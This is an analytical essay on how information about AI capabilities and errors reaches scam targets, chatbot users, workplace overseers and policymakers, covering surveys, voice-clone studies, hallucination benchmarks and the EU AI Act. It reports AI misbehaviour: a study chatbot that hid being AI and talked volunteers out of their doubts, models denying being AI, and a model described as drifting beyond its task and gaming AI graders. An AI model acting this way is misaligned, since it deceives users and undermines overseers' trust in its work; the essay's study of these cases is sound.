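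Warnings can do harm when they are false or out of date. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair. Similarly, if a company improves its chatbot but leaves the warning unchanged, people who follow it will doubt the chatbot as much as before, although less doubt is now justified.

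Agarwal and colleagues got the best results by letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and giving the uncertain ones to people. With the work divided this way, showing people the AI's estimates on the remaining cases hardly improved the results. The approach requires calibrated estimates and a task where someone can later establish the right answer, so it can suit fact-checking but not a quarrel with a friend.

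## What people know about AI deception and can detect

Most people learn about scams and deepfakes from the news, friends or a close call, not from a researcher's lesson. If specific knowledge protects people, those who already have it should lose less money. Surveys can show whether they do, but are less able to show that the knowledge is the cause.

### Hearing about a scam beforehand

The most relevant survey predates cheap voice cloning. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Exposed to Scams*, surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about businesses. Among people who had already heard of the scam, 9% lost money, compared with 34% of those who had not.

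Differences between scams could explain some of this gap. Only 3% of people targeted by fake tax collectors lost money, compared with 47% of those who encountered a fraudulent online seller, and the tax scam may have been better known. Suppose 80% of the people who had heard of their scam faced the tax scam and 20% faced the fake seller, with the reverse mix among everyone else. Then 12% of the informed and 38% of the uninformed would lose money even if knowledge made no difference. The real mix was surely less lopsided, but comparing people within each type of scam would be much more convincing. Memory may also widen the gap, since someone who hung up can easily feel afterwards that they had known about the scam all along.

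General knowledge of scams was also associated with safety. Of the people who ignored the scammer from the start, 30% said they knew about that scam and 49% said they knew how scammers operate in general. Among people who responded but kept their money, the figures were 12% and 25%. In this second group, 71% said something had felt wrong, so plain suspicion seems to have protected many of them late in the scam.

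People who discussed the offer with no one were more likely to lose money. Bank tellers, cashiers and other outsiders sometimes stepped in, and 51% of the people they tried to help avoided a loss. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, although it is lower than the rate of about 57% among everyone who responded to a scammer. The outsiders may still have helped, because they usually step in when someone is about to pay.

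### Verification and confidence among migrants

A small survey seems to support both checking suspicious messages and knowing about AI. In *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, Oluwasanya (2026) surveyed 31 professionals, almost all from Nigeria and living mainly in the UK and the United States. Estimated vulnerability was lower among people who put more effort into verifying suspicious messages and among those who felt more confident that they could tell AI content from human content.

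The survey estimated vulnerability with an index that combined people's worry about scams, whether they had recently been a target, low confidence about recognising AI content, and low effort to verify messages, but left out whether they had lost money. Oluwasanya then used three of those four components to predict the index, which made the prediction partly circular.

If the four components were unrelated and counted equally, any three of them would explain 75% of the variation in the index. Oluwasanya's model, which also included trust in the police, years abroad and sending money home, explained 88%. The way the index was built therefore largely accounts for its links with verification and confidence, and for the survey's strongest result, that earlier targeting predicts vulnerability.

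A better measure would still leave cause and effect unclear. Someone who has just fallen for a cloned voice will probably feel less confident about recognising the next one. In *Exposed to Scams*, a later report with the same main title, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) raise this problem about their own survey of 3,087 Americans. People who saw the world as unfair reported more losses to scams, but being cheated may have led them to see it that way. In the pilot for that survey, people's general confidence in their ability to cope was unrelated to whether they had lost money.

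There are good reasons to recommend verification whatever this survey shows. Raising people's confidence is a more doubtful goal, because they can feel sure that they recognise AI content and be wrong.

### What listeners can hear

Bhatti and colleagues found similar misplaced confidence when they played scam scripts in human and synthetic voices to 22 listeners. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Nearly half of the listeners were "very confident" about at least five of their 16 answers. The nine with cybersecurity training averaged 9.6 wrong answers, compared with 10 for the whole group.

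The overall score of 37.5% counts "unsure" as a wrong answer, so it doesn't prove that listeners did worse than chance. But their d′, which measures the ability to tell two categories apart, was close to zero.

Larger studies find that people have some ability to detect voice clones. When Barrington and colleagues asked 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated, they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, a d′ of about 0.7. In *VIPBench* (2026), a collection of human judgements about pairs of voice recordings, listeners judged a clone and the person it copied to be different people in 41% of responses. A scammer can tolerate that failure rate because calling another family costs very little.

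Knowing the speaker might help, but the evidence is thin. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which people detected a voice clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. A professor's voice is much less familiar than a daughter's, so this doesn't show how well parents would detect a clone of their child. The same paper cites three studies in which an education in computing made no difference to detection, so understanding how a system works evidently doesn't teach people to recognise its output.

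Every clip in Bhatti's study was a scam, whether the voice was human or AI-generated. A listener who correctly recognised a human voice would still have heard a request for a bank PIN or a credit card security code, so the request was a far better cue to the scam than the voice was.

### A week of texting with a chatbot

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend or court someone over weeks of messages, then steer them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues simulated the friendly stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and had them text two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was a program built mainly on Anthropic's model Claude. The program delayed its replies, added typing mistakes and had instructions to hide that it was AI.

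On the last day, each partner, chatbot or human, asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the chatbot asked, 46% of volunteers installed it, compared with 18% when the human asked. Greenberg (2026) reports in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that volunteers also trusted the chatbot more (3.78 versus 3.31 on a five-point scale).

These percentages represent about ten people and four people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The humans and the chatbot also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool respectively. The experiment shows that a chatbot can win people's trust, but it's weak evidence that chatbots do so better than professional criminals.

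Only one volunteer worked out without being told that a partner was AI, according to Greenberg. Others had doubts, but the chatbot talked them out of it. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a chatbot, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which earlier oddities seem like obvious signs once people know the truth. But hindsight bias can't explain how so many volunteers picked the right partner, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The conversations must have contained signs that volunteers could use once they had a reason to look.

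This is one of the better arguments for telling people what AI can do, but the volunteers learned that exactly one of two particular partners was AI, which is much more useful than anything a public message could tell them. The experiment didn't tell any group beforehand that some online friends are chatbots, so it can't show whether such a message would have helped.

Asking a conversation partner whether it is AI is poor protection. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of the question to each of three models 20 times, and no model ever identified itself as AI. In a 2026 retest that Greenberg describes, Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 identified themselves as AI when told that deceiving people was unethical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. When asked only whether they were AI or a bot, ChatGPT identified itself as AI less than half the time and Claude never did.

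Anthropic told Greenberg that the original experiment used a discontinued model, and that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that those conversations probably included the request to invest, and that a scam is much easier to recognise from that request than from weeks of friendly chat.

Former scam workers told Gressel's team that senior staff take over from the chatbot when it is time to extract money, so recognising the chatbot may not protect people. A rule against investing on the advice of anyone met only online would apply to both the chatbot and the person who replaces it.

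### Dismissing real evidence as fake

People who know that AI can fake anything may also reject things that are true. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, argues that this has been a bigger problem than deepfakes themselves in Sudan, where civil war began in April 2023. Deepfakes were fairly rare there, but general suspicion and false claims that something was a deepfake added to the confusion.

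In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording was AI-generated, although it was authentic. He supported the claim with a statement about what AI can do, arguing that it had become easy to imitate anyone's voice. This was an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, the advantage liars gain when people know that recordings can be faked.

The liar's dividend comes from people overestimating how common fakes are. Suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that a politician made a corrupt deal. If the deal happened, there is a 20% chance that a recording will leak, and if it didn't, there is a 1% chance that someone will release a convincing fake. A recording should then raise the voters' estimate of guilt from 50% to 95%. But if they believe the chance of a fake is 10%, the same recording should raise it only to 67%, which benefits the politician.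 A message that only describes what AI can do leaves people to guess how common fakes are.

Ardol seems to have gained very little from the denial. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on it and found that 91.4% rejected the denial and 1.9% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, while others rejected the denial because of Ardol's reputation. The first argument led to the right answer in 2023, but anyone who still believes it could mistake a newer fake for a real recording.

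Suspicion had more effect in the case of Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a false story that he was dead and dismissed later footage of him as fake. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, in which 47.4% of the 378 people who had seen a later video of him disbelieved it or were unsure. Some rumours involved a twin or a double, so AI can't account for all of the doubt. Many people also wanted the story to be true, and a better understanding of AI might not change that.

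Commenters also did well on an actual deepfake, but often for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2024, a presenter posted a fabricated recording of the army's commander ordering an attack on civilians. Of 106 of the most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's motives or reputation. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended the orders. Many of the commenters might have believed a fake that suited their politics.

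Popular comments on X don't represent the Sudanese public, and Mohamed didn't measure how much harm either kind of deception caused. The claim that suspicion did more damage than actual deepfakes is therefore unproven, but it is plausible, particularly given the Hemedti survey. The experiments on real videos wrongly labelled as deepfakes give some independent reason to take it seriously.

### Call-back rules and family passwords

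If people can't hear that a voice is fake, telling them that AI can copy voices helps only by giving them a reason to follow a procedure. Many already know that AI can do this. Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) reports a survey of 1,614 American adults in which 89% believed that AI can already produce convincing scam calls and 24.8% had lost money. At most 11% didn't hold that belief, so at least 14% of the sample both held it and had lost money. These figures need some caution because some of those people may have formed the belief after their loss, and Truecaller sells call-blocking software.

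People can also know that voice cloning exists without believing it could work on them. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 Americans aged 70 to 94. Most were familiar with the threat, but some couldn't believe they would fall for it.

The usual procedural advice is to agree on a family password and to call back on a trusted number. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends both, and suggests practising the password regularly. Many of LaRubbio's participants had already agreed on code words or were already calling relatives to check suspicious stories. When a caller claimed to be her grandson, one participant said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and the caller hung up.

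Other families take precautions only after someone they know is scammed. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind people prove their identity to government services, describes a participant whose neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call in an AI-generated voice. The participant's family later set up code words.

These accounts show that some people adopt the advice and that it can work. No experiment seems to have tested whether families with a password lose less money than families without one, or how often people remember to ask for it in a crisis. Researchers could run such an experiment by randomly assigning consenting families to agree on a password, learn a call-back rule or receive a general warning, then staging a call in a cloned voice months later. They would also need to arrange some genuine requests, to see whether people refused those.

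Such a trial might find that the password works when people use it, but that they rarely do. Suppose that 80% of people remember the word, half of those think to ask for it during a frightening call, and 90% of those who ask refuse to pay when the caller doesn't know it. The password would then stop only 36% of the scams. LaRubbio and colleagues identify the same weakness, since people have to become suspicious before they ask, and better voice clones give them less reason to be suspicious.

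A family could avoid this by tying the procedure to the request, for example by agreeing to call back whenever anyone asks for money by phone, however genuine the voice sounds. The phone could also remind them to do so. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) reports that people heed spoken warnings about scam calls.

Calling back doesn't work when the relative doesn't answer, which worried some of LaRubbio's participants, so a family needs a second person to call. Calling back still has a smaller downside than the other rule younger relatives had suggested, ignoring unknown callers and letting them leave a message. Participants who followed that rule had missed urgent medical calls.

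## What users, overseers and policymakers are told about AI

Outside experiments, people learn about AI's abilities and errors from whatever a company, an employer or a government decides to publish. Chatbot users see a line of text near the box they type in. Overseers, the people who have to catch an AI system's mistakes at work, may get instructions and a training course. Policymakers get reports, official test results and sometimes a live demonstration.

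### Notices for chatbot users

Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes ChatGPT's standing notice, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice combines a general caution with an instruction to check, but it doesn't explain how to check or which kinds of answer most need checking.

OpenAI gives better advice elsewhere. Its *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists typical errors, such as wrong dates, invented quotations and citations, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* adds that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, involves complex or very specific details, or depends on recent information. It also warns that ChatGPT can misread the sources it links to, so readers should open them and check that they support the answer. This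 warning combines information about reliability with a way to check, and it corrects the natural mistake of treating a link as proof.

Anthropic's help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, says that Claude can be wrong about current events and can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact. It advises against relying on Claude as the only source.

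Both companies have already written something more useful than a line about mistakes, but few people will see it while using the chatbot. OpenAI's is in a guide for teenagers, which a lawyer asking ChatGPT for a precedent won't be reading. OpenAI could show the relevant sentence whenever someone asks for a citation or asks about recent news. Research on habituation suggests that people would be slower to tune out a notice that appears only sometimes, though nobody seems to have tried this with chatbots.

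Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, defended the general advice in 2025, saying OpenAI would keep telling users to double-check until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains," according to the Free Press Journal. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether anyone needs a warning, but it doesn't help decide which answers should carry one.

### How often a model guesses

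Some published figures are much more specific. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Three weeks earlier, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%.

These numbers are easy to misread. The 59% is not the share of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test behind both figures, defines the rate like this:

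hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it guesses on them instead of saying that it doesn't know. A model that answers most questions correctly and guesses at the rest will have a high rate but may give few wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Together, these give a rough estimate of how many of every 100 questions each model gets right, gets wrong or leaves without a definite answer. The last column counts only definite answers, meaning those that were right or wrong.

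| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Definite answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 24% |

GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. If it scored at least as high as Fable 5.1, which got 68% right, then it gave wrong answers to at most 19 of every 100 questions. The 59% may look alarming, but it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right, including those it left unanswered.

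Figures like these can help a user decide how far to trust a confident answer and which model to choose. When Argon gives a confident answer on this test, it is wrong about one time in 25, compared with about one in five for Opus 5.5. Per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gives about 17 more right answers than Argon and 15 more wrong ones. Opus is the better choice for someone who can easily check its answers, or who loses little when one is wrong. Someone who would act on a wrong answer about a drug dose is better off with Argon, even though it gives no full answer half the time.

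The hallucination rate alone doesn't help much with either decision. The last column would be more useful to the public, because it gives what a reader wants to know about an answer on the screen.

Even that column doesn't describe ordinary use, so it doesn't show that one in five of Opus 5.5's everyday answers is false. The test has 3,000 questions and doesn't let models search the web (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). In October 2026, the company also removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so most models score lower on the new version even though they haven't got worse.

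A professional might want to know which subjects to check most carefully. The original test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers 42 topics in six domains, including law and health, so its data could in principle be used to find out. But the public chart adjusts the scores within each domain to compare models. A lawyer can use that chart to see which model does best on law, but not whether a given model is worse at law than at business.

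Figures from different sources can also look impossible to reconcile. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's launch post for the same model listed 2%. Fortune (2026) found that the post had listed 4.2% a few hours earlier, and that the same edit had lowered the figure for an older model from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of how the available models performed.

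The 2% and 51% figures could both be accurate. An error rate over all answers will be far lower than one that leaves out every correct answer, and the questions behind the 2% figure may have been much easier. But both figures are called a "hallucination rate," and a user who sees them side by side could reasonably decide to ignore them, so reliability information has to state what each figure is a percentage of.

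Such information also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's rate on this test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. Google's rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, as the newer model attempted more questions and got more of them right. By mid-November Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Scores can also depend on the effort setting. On a test of reading long documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at "high" effort and 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" effort.

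People can't keep up with how AI performance varies by model and setting, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to. A company could do it for them by tying its notice to the model and setting in use. It is less certain that including an error rate in that notice would improve users' decisions, since the experiments with stated error rates used one invented medical task.

### Right once and right every time

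A high score may not show how reliably a model does easy work. Suppose two models each answer 97% of easy questions correctly. The first always fails the same three questions in every 100, while the second can solve all of them but makes random slips on 3% of its attempts. If each model attempts every question four times, the first gets 97% of the questions right all four times and the second only about 89% (0.97⁴).

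The two models also need different checks. Users of the second can usually catch a mistake by asking again, because the answers will disagree. The first will repeat its mistake with the same confidence, so its users need to know which questions it gets wrong.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks to measure both what the models can do and how consistently they do it. One task, for example, is to count how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try, and with repeated tries all five could solve every family. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

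So the best models behave more like the second model in the example. They mostly have the ability but don't use it every time, so asking again or rewording the question is a sensible habit for easy tasks. This check is incomplete, because a user who gets two different answers still doesn't know which one is right.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on these easy tasks, at 92.4%. The same model guesses on 59% of the factual questions it can't answer correctly, so calling it either reliable or unreliable would tell users very little.

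Kelly and colleagues used only original questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong in testing, and a failure on each question had to look absurd, so the results probably overstate how often these models fail on easy tasks in general. The kinds of failure may be more informative than the rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. "Check anything the AI has counted or read off a picture" would be a short, specific message with some evidence behind it.

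Asking a model where it is weak may not be a reliable alternative. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this on models that can interpret images. Researchers showed each model examples of one kind of visual question and asked what percentage of 100 new ones it would get right. The average prediction was about 84%, whether the model had answered the examples correctly or failed them every time. The models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds of question in 52% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and in 58% to 68% with other sets of examples. The average results of other models identified it in 94% of pairs.

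Published tests of similar models are a much better guide to a system's weak spots than the system's own description of them. If models share their weak spots, asking a second chatbot to check the first will help least on the questions the first is most likely to get wrong.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on what people who work with AI should know. Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, given their experience and the setting. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 doesn't specify whether employers should give staff a talk on how AI is powerful and sometimes wrong, which could meet much of that definition,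 or teach them to recognise the errors of the particular program they use.

Article 13 is far more specific, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Suppliers must provide instructions covering the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the oversight measures it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system performs on particular groups of people.

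Information about the circumstances that reduce accuracy is probably more useful to an overseer than the overall accuracy figure. If a recruitment program correctly assesses 92% of 500 applications, an overseer who knows only this should expect 40 errors, and would find about eight of them by checking 100 applications at random. If the overseer also learns from the instructions that accuracy falls to 75% for people with career breaks, and 100 of the applicants have one, checking those 100 would find 25 of the 40 errors.

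Article 14 requires suppliers to design the same high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret and overrule the output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

Awareness is the weakest part of Article 14. Most students who had only heard that the automated aid in their simulated spacecraft could fail still missed its first failure. The article also sets a procedure for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check doesn't depend on either person being suspicious, but both may make the same mistake if they have seen the system's answer.

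None of the three articles requires anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. An employer could do this with little effort by mixing known mistakes and correct results into normal work and counting how many of each the overseer rejects. The test would also show staff what a failure looks like, and on the spacecraft task that worked better than a warning.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments now in force, delays the rules for many high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028.

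| Article | What people should learn | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (AI literacy) | Enough to use AI in an informed way in their own job | Since February 2025, amended in July 2026 |
| 13 (instructions for use) | Accuracy, what reduces it, and how to oversee the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 14 (human oversight) | Limits, signs of malfunction, automation bias, and how to overrule the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |

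The amendments also changed Article 4, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026) list AI literacy among the key changes. The European Commission had proposed to remove the duty from companies and have governments encourage literacy instead. The final version seems to leave companies with some duty, since Lewis Silkin (2026) still advise them to document their AI literacy measures "in a proportionate way." The vaguest of the three duties is therefore the one now in force, and European employers can supervise a recruitment program until the end of 2027 without the detailed instructions that the law will eventually require.

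### System cards

AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Some system cards run to more than 100 pages. They give a lot of space to whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives people or resists instructions. That focus is sensible for a document that helps to justify a release, but an overseer with 50 pieces of work to review in a morning needs to know where to look first.

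Users can learn what to check from some published results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that asked questions about images after the images had been removed. An earlier model, o3, still gave confident answers about 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The figures are old, but users can easily apply the lesson by checking that the system received the file it claims to have read.

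*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes another case that overseers should check. Four leading models correctly answered all 52 standard problems that had solutions, but they differed in whether they rejected a false premise, which the same set also tested. An engineer who had seen only the perfect scores would have no reason to check whether the task made sense.

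The study also found that mid-ranking models' wrong answers on harder problems mostly came from recognisable textbook shortcuts. An engineer who knows these shortcuts could use them very effectively to spot errors, but this wouldn't work on the weakest models, whose errors mostly followed no named pattern. The harder set had only 25 problems, so a model that solved 23 could have a true success rate anywhere from 75% to 98%. This makes the scores a poor basis for deciding which of the best models needs less supervision.

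Independent reviewers sometimes give more usable warnings than developers do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, often drifts beyond its task, and is good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. A supervisor could therefore compare the result with the original request and avoid relying on another AI model to grade it. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, and he gives no rates for these failures.

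Organisations can also test a model on their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models this way (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. Few companies will run a formal trial, but they could learn something about how reliable a model is on the cases they handle by keeping a list of the errors staff find. They would need a new list for each new model.

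### Capability evidence for policymakers

Policymakers have to decide how much to spend on a risk, or whether to regulate it, so they need to know what AI can do, how often, how soon and with what consequences. They rarely have to judge whether a single answer or video is right.

In May 2023, US Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording of a speech in his own voice that he had never given. Software trained on his past speeches had copied his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. This vivid capability statement proved that such fakes were possible, but it couldn't show how often criminals were making them or how many people would fall for them.

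The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that, in official tests, AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. A minister can learn more from these rates than from one successful attack, because they include failures and show a trend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, describes what AI can do, how its capabilities could lead to harm and what safeguards are possible, but it doesn't recommend particular policies. It also covers the limits of its evidence, reporting that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, and that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested. Policymakers who read only the capability findings would miss these reasons to treat the findings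 with caution.

The extended parallel process model implies that a frightening account of what AI can do would tend to push officials towards avoidance or denial if it came without workable options. But the model came from research on individuals protecting themselves, and it may not apply to a senator, who has staff, can call witnesses and may benefit politically from a frightening problem.

### Whether the evidence changes minds

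No experiment seems to have shown officials what AI can do and then measured whether their beliefs became more accurate. The closest one measured attention. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others did neither. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, and both did better than the emails with neither. But clicking a link doesn't show whether the reader ends up with a correct view.

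Research on other subjects gives more reason to hope that specific evidence helps. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors changed their beliefs when they learned the results of policy evaluations. In another, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

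Officials did change policy here, but the message had a great advantage because it concerned a cheap measure that had already worked and that a mayor could adopt almost at once. It was much more like procedural advice than a demonstration of voice cloning. If a trial established that banks lose less to scams when they delay large transfers to new payees, my guess is that officials would respond in the same way to being told so, and that a demonstration alone would do less. This extrapolates from tax letters to AI and could easily be wrong.

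Studies of citizens mostly measure how worried people are about AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the common complaint that dramatic warnings distract people from present harms. The experiments had no correct level of worry to compare people's answers with, so they don't show whether people were worrying about the right things.

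Researchers could also test whether information about AI makes legislative staff better at discriminating between what it can and can't do, or just more suspicious. They could randomly assign staff to watch a live demonstration, read a page of test results that included failures, or read a general statement that AI is advancing quickly. They would then ask everyone whether a current system can do each of 20 tasks, of which it can actually do ten. Alarm alone would make staff say yes more often to both kinds of task. Asking them to divide a budget between several risks would show whether what they saw or read changed their choices.

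### Arguments against showing officials what AI can do

People who demonstrate AI systems show the attempts that worked. If a system succeeds at a task 3% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of recording at least one success, and the audience will see only the successes. Presenters can address this by reporting the number of attempts, or by running the demonstration live on a task the audience picks.

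But a system that usually fails can still help a fraudster, who can send a thousand messages and doesn't need most of them to work. A hospital needs its system to be right every time. Policymakers therefore need both of the measures that Kelly and colleagues separate. Performance over repeated tries is more useful for judging the risk of misuse, since failed attempts may do the attacker little harm. Consistency is more useful for judging whether the system is safe to rely on.

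A second problem is that an AI can have a dangerous capability without being likely to cause harm. Someone has to want to misuse the capability, get past the safeguards and find a victim, and simpler methods may already work. A demonstration of a charming chatbot, for example, would leave out the people who take over the conversation in a romance scam to get the money. Official reports can address this by publishing incident data alongside test results. But there will be little incident data for new capabilities, and people will be harmed while more is collected.

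Information about AI capabilities also goes out of date, sometimes before a committee has finished its inquiry. A claim that AI can't do something may become false as the technology improves. In Sudan in 2023, it was fair to argue that AI couldn't copy a voice speaking local slang, but that would be dangerous advice now. The claim that AI can copy a voice from a short recording will stay true. Error rates can move in either direction, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026. Officials can therefore base a law on something AI can do with much more confidence than on something it can't, and any reassurance should include a date and the name of the model.

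The most serious objection to telling people what AI can do is that the details can help some of them cause harm. A report that explains how a tester got past a model's safeguards is partly a set of instructions for doing the same. Even a little information about reliability can have this effect. If a company tells customers that its call-screening app misses clones made by one type of voice generator, scammers also learn which type to buy.

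People who need protection usually need different details from people who might misuse the information. A minister needs to know that testers bypassed the safeguards, how much skill and time it took, and whether the developer has fixed the problem. The exact wording the testers used is useful mainly to the developer and to attackers. When the developer can fix a weakness, it makes sense to tell the developer first and publish after the fix.

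Publishing only part of a test can also preserve much of its value. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their questions. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its factual questions private, and found that 86 models' scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). Both withhold questions for a different reason, to stop models from learning the answers, but the correlation suggests that outsiders can check a good deal from a sample.

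Secrecy has its own drawbacks, because citizens can't judge a policy that rests on a confidential briefing, and a company that decides what is too dangerous to publish can also hide what is merely embarrassing. Letting an independent body see everything and publish a summary would reduce that risk. Keeping quiet about a weakness that nobody can fix, such as the ease of copying a voice, does little to protect people, since criminals already know about it.
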